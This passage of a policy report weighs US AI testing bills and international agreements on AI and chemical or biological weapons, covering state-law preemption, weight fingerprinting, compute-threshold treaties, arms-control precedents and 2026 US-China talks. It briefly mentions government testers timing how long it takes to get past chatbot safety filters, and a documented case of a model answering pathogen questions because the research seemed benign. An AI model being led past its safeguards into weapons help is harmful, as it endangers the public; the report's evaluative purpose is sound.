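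But the July text also removed the three-year limit, so the narrower override would have been permanent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. For weapons tests, the exchange would have been acceptable, because the state laws give officials few results and the federal bill would have given them many. The greater loss would have been in whistleblower protection. The bill would have let employees report incidents confidentially but would not have protected them from dismissal, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticised. The bill's override did not clearly cover California's whistleblower rules, though a company would probably have argued that it did.

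The newer bills would largely leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor the MONITOR Act would displace stronger state laws. This makes the bills easier to defend to state governments, but it removes companies' main reason for supporting a federal law. The issue remains unsettled because the Senate leaders' draft would keep an override of state law.

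Open models from abroad raise the hardest objection to these proposals. A Chinese laboratory doesn't need an American licence to post a model online. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer covers some foreign companies, but a $1 million daily fine would do little to deter one with no American assets. If foreign open models gave as much help with chemistry as American ones, the rules would slow American companies and leave the danger about the same.

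Compulsory testing would still be useful in that situation as an early warning. If officials learn in September what the best American models can do in chemistry, they can expect freely available models to do the same later, and use the time to warn chemical suppliers and improve the screening of DNA orders. This benefit does not depend on stopping any model, so it is a stronger argument for rules on access and reporting than for licences, whose value depends much more on how many developers they bind.

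Congress should therefore prioritize access and reporting, fund the testers properly, and keep a narrow emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Requiring approval for every release would be justified only once the tests were good enough to support a refusal, and the tests for chemistry and explosives are not good enough.

In Case A, under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials would probably learn of an alarming chemical result before release, but none of the four proposals in the table expressly requires a test on explosives. In Case B, only Warner's July bill might cover the university's genome model, because the bill has no size threshold. In Case C, none of the proposals would apply to the firm, almost certainly, because its molecule generator is small and the firm never releases it.

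## Proposals for an international agreement on AI and weapons

American testing laws would do little about open models from abroad, but an international agreement might help. No government appears to have published a proposed text for one on AI and chemical or biological weapons, so the proposals come mainly from researchers and commentators. They range from sharing test methods to putting inspectors in data centres.

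### What an agreement could contain

The least demanding option is to share test methods. Governments would agree on how to measure a model's help with chemistry or biology, what to compare it with, and which score should cause concern. They would then need to check that their testers get comparable results. Two governments could do this by testing the same open model on harmless substitute tasks, without revealing their sensitive questions or anything about their own companies' models. The OPCW already does something similar with its designated laboratories, which must correctly analyse identical samples to keep their status. But sharing methods would not oblige anyone to run a test.

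Governments could also promise to notify each other of dangerous findings. They might disclose only that some model had passed an agreed threshold in chemistry, which would be enough for other countries to warn their chemical suppliers. This promise is hard to verify because a government that sends no notice may have found nothing or may be hiding something. Once a model is public, other countries can test it and ask why they had no warning. If a company keeps the model in-house, other countries would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence services.

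A stronger version would require developers to submit their results in confidence. Tech Policy Press proposes compulsory submission of CBRN test results to an outside expert body, with formal channels between developers and institutions such as the OPCW. That body would need to confirm that the model tested is the one in use. A developer could compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from the tested model's weights and submit it with the results. If the weights of the model in use later give the same hash, the two models are almost certainly identical. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so each update would need a new one. It is harder to verify that the results are complete, and inspectors would probably have to repeat some tests on the developer's premises and interview its staff.

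The OPCW would also need a new mandate, and a single negative vote can block a formal amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies could instead report their results to the national authority that every member of the convention must have, which could forward them to the OPCW. The authority would need legal power to obtain the results, so this route depends on national access laws like the ones Congress has yet to pass. Biology and explosives have no equivalent of the OPCW. The OPCW's security is also a concern, since in 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack its network from a car parked nearby.

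Common minimum safeguards would be easier to check. Countries might agree that every public chatbot must have filters for chemical and biological requests, and that developers must verify users' identities before giving them advanced access. A foreign government could open an account and measure how long its testers take to get past the filters, much as AISI does now. The agreement should give those testers permission, since companies' usage policies ban such requests. Outsiders could not use this method to check whether a company protects its weights from theft.

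The most demanding option is a treaty with inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Their main aim is to stop anyone building AI much smarter than people, but they also expect the treaty to reduce misuse. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To verify compliance, it would track AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

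These limits suit chatbots better than design tools. Evo 2, at about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, would be over the ban unless the coalition exempted scientific models. But the largest protein model in Maiwald's study of data filtering took only about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the monitored range. If each of 16 H100s performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training uses 40% of that capacity, the time needed is:

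6 × 10²¹ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 940,000 seconds, or about 11 days

Someone could therefore train a small virus-related model on permitted chips without inspectors knowing. But the treaty is the only one of the five options that would clearly affect explosives, because it limits large models regardless of subject. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

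### Lessons from five earlier agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements for lessons AI negotiators could use. The last column of the table applies its cases to AI models.

| Agreement | How members check on each other | What went wrong | Lesson for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspections of nuclear facilities | Iran hid a nuclear programme until an exile group exposed it in 2002 | Track a scarce input, such as chips |
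| START treaties between the US and Russia | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | A two-country deal can collapse over an unrelated dispute |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining | Inspection powers need enforcement behind them |
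| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Voluntary exchange of information | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Don't require unanimity to update a threshold |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly reports, with no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff | Don't rely on members to report on themselves |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. Their cases also show that people other than inspectors often discover cheating. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and an exile group revealed Iran's. The same lesson applies to AI, because many of the people who would know about a hidden test result are company employees. Any agreement should therefore protect employees who report violations, including those who report to a foreign or international body.

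Under the START treaties, inspectors could count missiles, and a destroyed missile was gone. Counting works poorly for AI models because a model is a file, and a developer who deletes one copy may have others. No inspector could confirm that a country had given up a dangerous model. Inspectors could realistically check how many chips a site has, whether a company's public service has working filters, and whether a model matches the fingerprint of the tested version.

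Another problem is that test results can be sensitive. An inspector who watches a model answer a question about weapons may learn the answer, and some inspectors will come from countries that want it. In chemical inspections, finding a nerve agent in a sample doesn't teach the inspector how to make it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a partial solution called managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host country may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. Logging off the computers would make an AI inspection pointless, but the limit on analysis is worth copying. Test software could run on the developer's machines and report only whether the model had crossed a threshold. Both sides could first try the software on an open model to build trust in it. A rival could use even a yes-or-no result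 to work out which company's model was worth stealing, so few people should see it.

Most of these institutions have weak enforcement powers. The IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council and its own members. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights and privileges in 2021, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from stronger measures. An AI agreement could avoid the Council by making some penalties automatic, such as the loss of access to shared test methods or imported chips. Those penalties would hurt most countries, but neither would do much to the United States, and China is already building its own chips.

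Verification also can't keep a country in an agreement. IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, and the United States left it in 2018 anyway.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). American and Chinese experts were already discussing AI safety and biosecurity unofficially. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for NTI, Teran (2026) saw remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after the summit as a sign that the governments might cooperate on these subjects too.

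On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, leaving chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). At the Washington summit that week, the leaders agreed to set up an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

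The United States and China have only discussed shared methods for testing AI. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks.

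No reported outcome mentions AI's use in chemical or biological weapons, though the leaders may have discussed it privately. The closest outcome concerned drugs. After the September summit, the American side welcomed China's decision to control exports of two more precursor chemicals for fentanyl, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments can evidently coordinate on named chemicals while they argue about trade and technology.

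Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Whether an agreement is realistic

Calls for an international agreement grew in August, after reports of AI-designed viruses. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, describes those calls as "disconnected from reality". *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) bases the argument on several premises, some much stronger than others.

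Lewis starts from the premise that fear led Cold War leaders to reach agreements, because they remembered the Second World War and had come close to a nuclear war over Cuba. Nobody has had a comparable fright over AI. Other history supports the link between fear and agreement, since governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. That is also a reason to have a text ready before a crisis, as Scher and colleagues recommend. The Biological Weapons Convention is a partial counterexample because no such crisis preceded it, but the Soviet Union signed it and then cheated on a vast scale, which tends to support Lewis's argument.

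Lewis also doubts that the other powers want an agreement. He wrote on 31 August that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Within a month China had agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, which weakens his argument. He adds that China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development, and nothing announced since contradicts that.

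He also assumes that each extra participant makes agreement harder, so he would not start at the UN or give company executives an equal seat. Yet he accepts that an agreement without China has limited value, and that Russia, Europe and perhaps India will want to take part. A small agreement would not last long by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted development, developers in another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

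China might also negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis writes that in conventional arms talks, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. China could propose a compute threshold that works the same way, but sharing test methods would not limit anyone's models. Former officials in Chow's report think talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

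Lewis is most convincing on verification. Brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, and remote checks are difficult without consent. He cites the American bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show it was making biological weapons. The Americans in fact suspected it of making a nerve agent, which makes the example even more relevant to chemistry. An agreement on testing would avoid this difficulty because officials would examine models instead of factories, but they would have to deal with copying and secrecy.

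The weakest premise is that biological weapons are easy to make but so hard to use that AI changes little. Lewis writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. This overlooks the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The risk of infecting one's own side may deter a government but is less likely to deter a lone attacker. The premise also doesn't apply to chemical weapons, which Syria used repeatedly.

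Nathan Paxton argues the opposite in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September. Because the same biological tools can serve good or bad purposes, governments must guess each other's intentions, and rivals tend to assume the worst. American politicians and executives talk of locking China out of a technology that some of them think could end humanity. China might see that as a threat and, as suspicion spread from AI to biology, start to believe that the United States wanted biological weapons. Each country's defensive work would then look aggressive to the other. NTI says that if the AI companies' reports are correct, Trump and Xi must start work on this now.

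Those reports include Anthropic's first documented cases of misuse that could support biological weapons development. In one, the model answered a user because the research appeared to be about weakening a pathogen. These cases are evidence of misuse by individual users, but they don't show that governments are misreading each other.

Lewis argues that countries need a shared sense of danger before they can reach an agreement, while Paxton sees the lack of that shared sense as a reason to talk. Lewis is probably right about a treaty that limits what countries can build. But comparing test methods and warning each other of dangerous findings require much less trust, and the United States and China have already agreed to set up a forum where their officials could arrange both. They could start by defining a serious chemical or biological test result as an incident that the forum covers. Paxton's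 case for starting now is therefore stronger, as long as the first steps are this modest.

### Access to peaceful science, and open models

Many countries have no frontier developer, so for them an agreement would mainly limit what they can use. They have reason to be wary. The biological and chemical treaties both promise cooperation in peaceful science, but some members have long complained that export controls undermine that promise, and the same dispute is holding up the talks in Geneva. Companies are also narrowing access. Teran reports that they are building closed biological data sets and offering their most advanced tools through managed-access programmes for enterprises.

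Wasil and colleagues find that successful agreements offer members something in return. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy, and the OPCW trains specialists in chemical safety. An AI agreement could guarantee approved laboratories in every member country access to hosted models and the right to appeal refusals. Members could also help run the tests, which would give them a reason to trust the results. Some of this help might reach a government with a hidden weapons programme, but members of the existing treaties already accept that risk. Without such benefits, an agreement would probably attract few countries beyond those that already have the technology.

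Open models make an international agreement harder, because they are often the only advanced models that poorly funded laboratories can adapt and run themselves. An open release also can't be undone, so any rule has to apply before the model is released.

The United States and China, the two governments whose support matters most, are both promoting open models, so neither is likely to accept a general ban. American officials want the world to adopt their country's models, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI. A narrower promise has a better chance of being accepted. Each government would have the most capable models tested for chemical and biological dangers before an open release, and would hold back any that exceeded an agreed danger threshold. Neither country benefits if strangers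 can download expert help with nerve agents. The promise would leave nearly all open models available, but it would work only if other countries with capable developers eventually joined.

In Case A, no international agreement yet covers the company's tests, and even if submission to the OPCW were compulsory, no international body would receive its explosives results. In Case B, the inspection treaty would ban training a new genome model as large as Evo 2 unless the coalition exempted it. A rule on testing before open release would help only if it covered specialised tools. In Case C, almost certainly none of the five options would cover the firm's small in-house generator.
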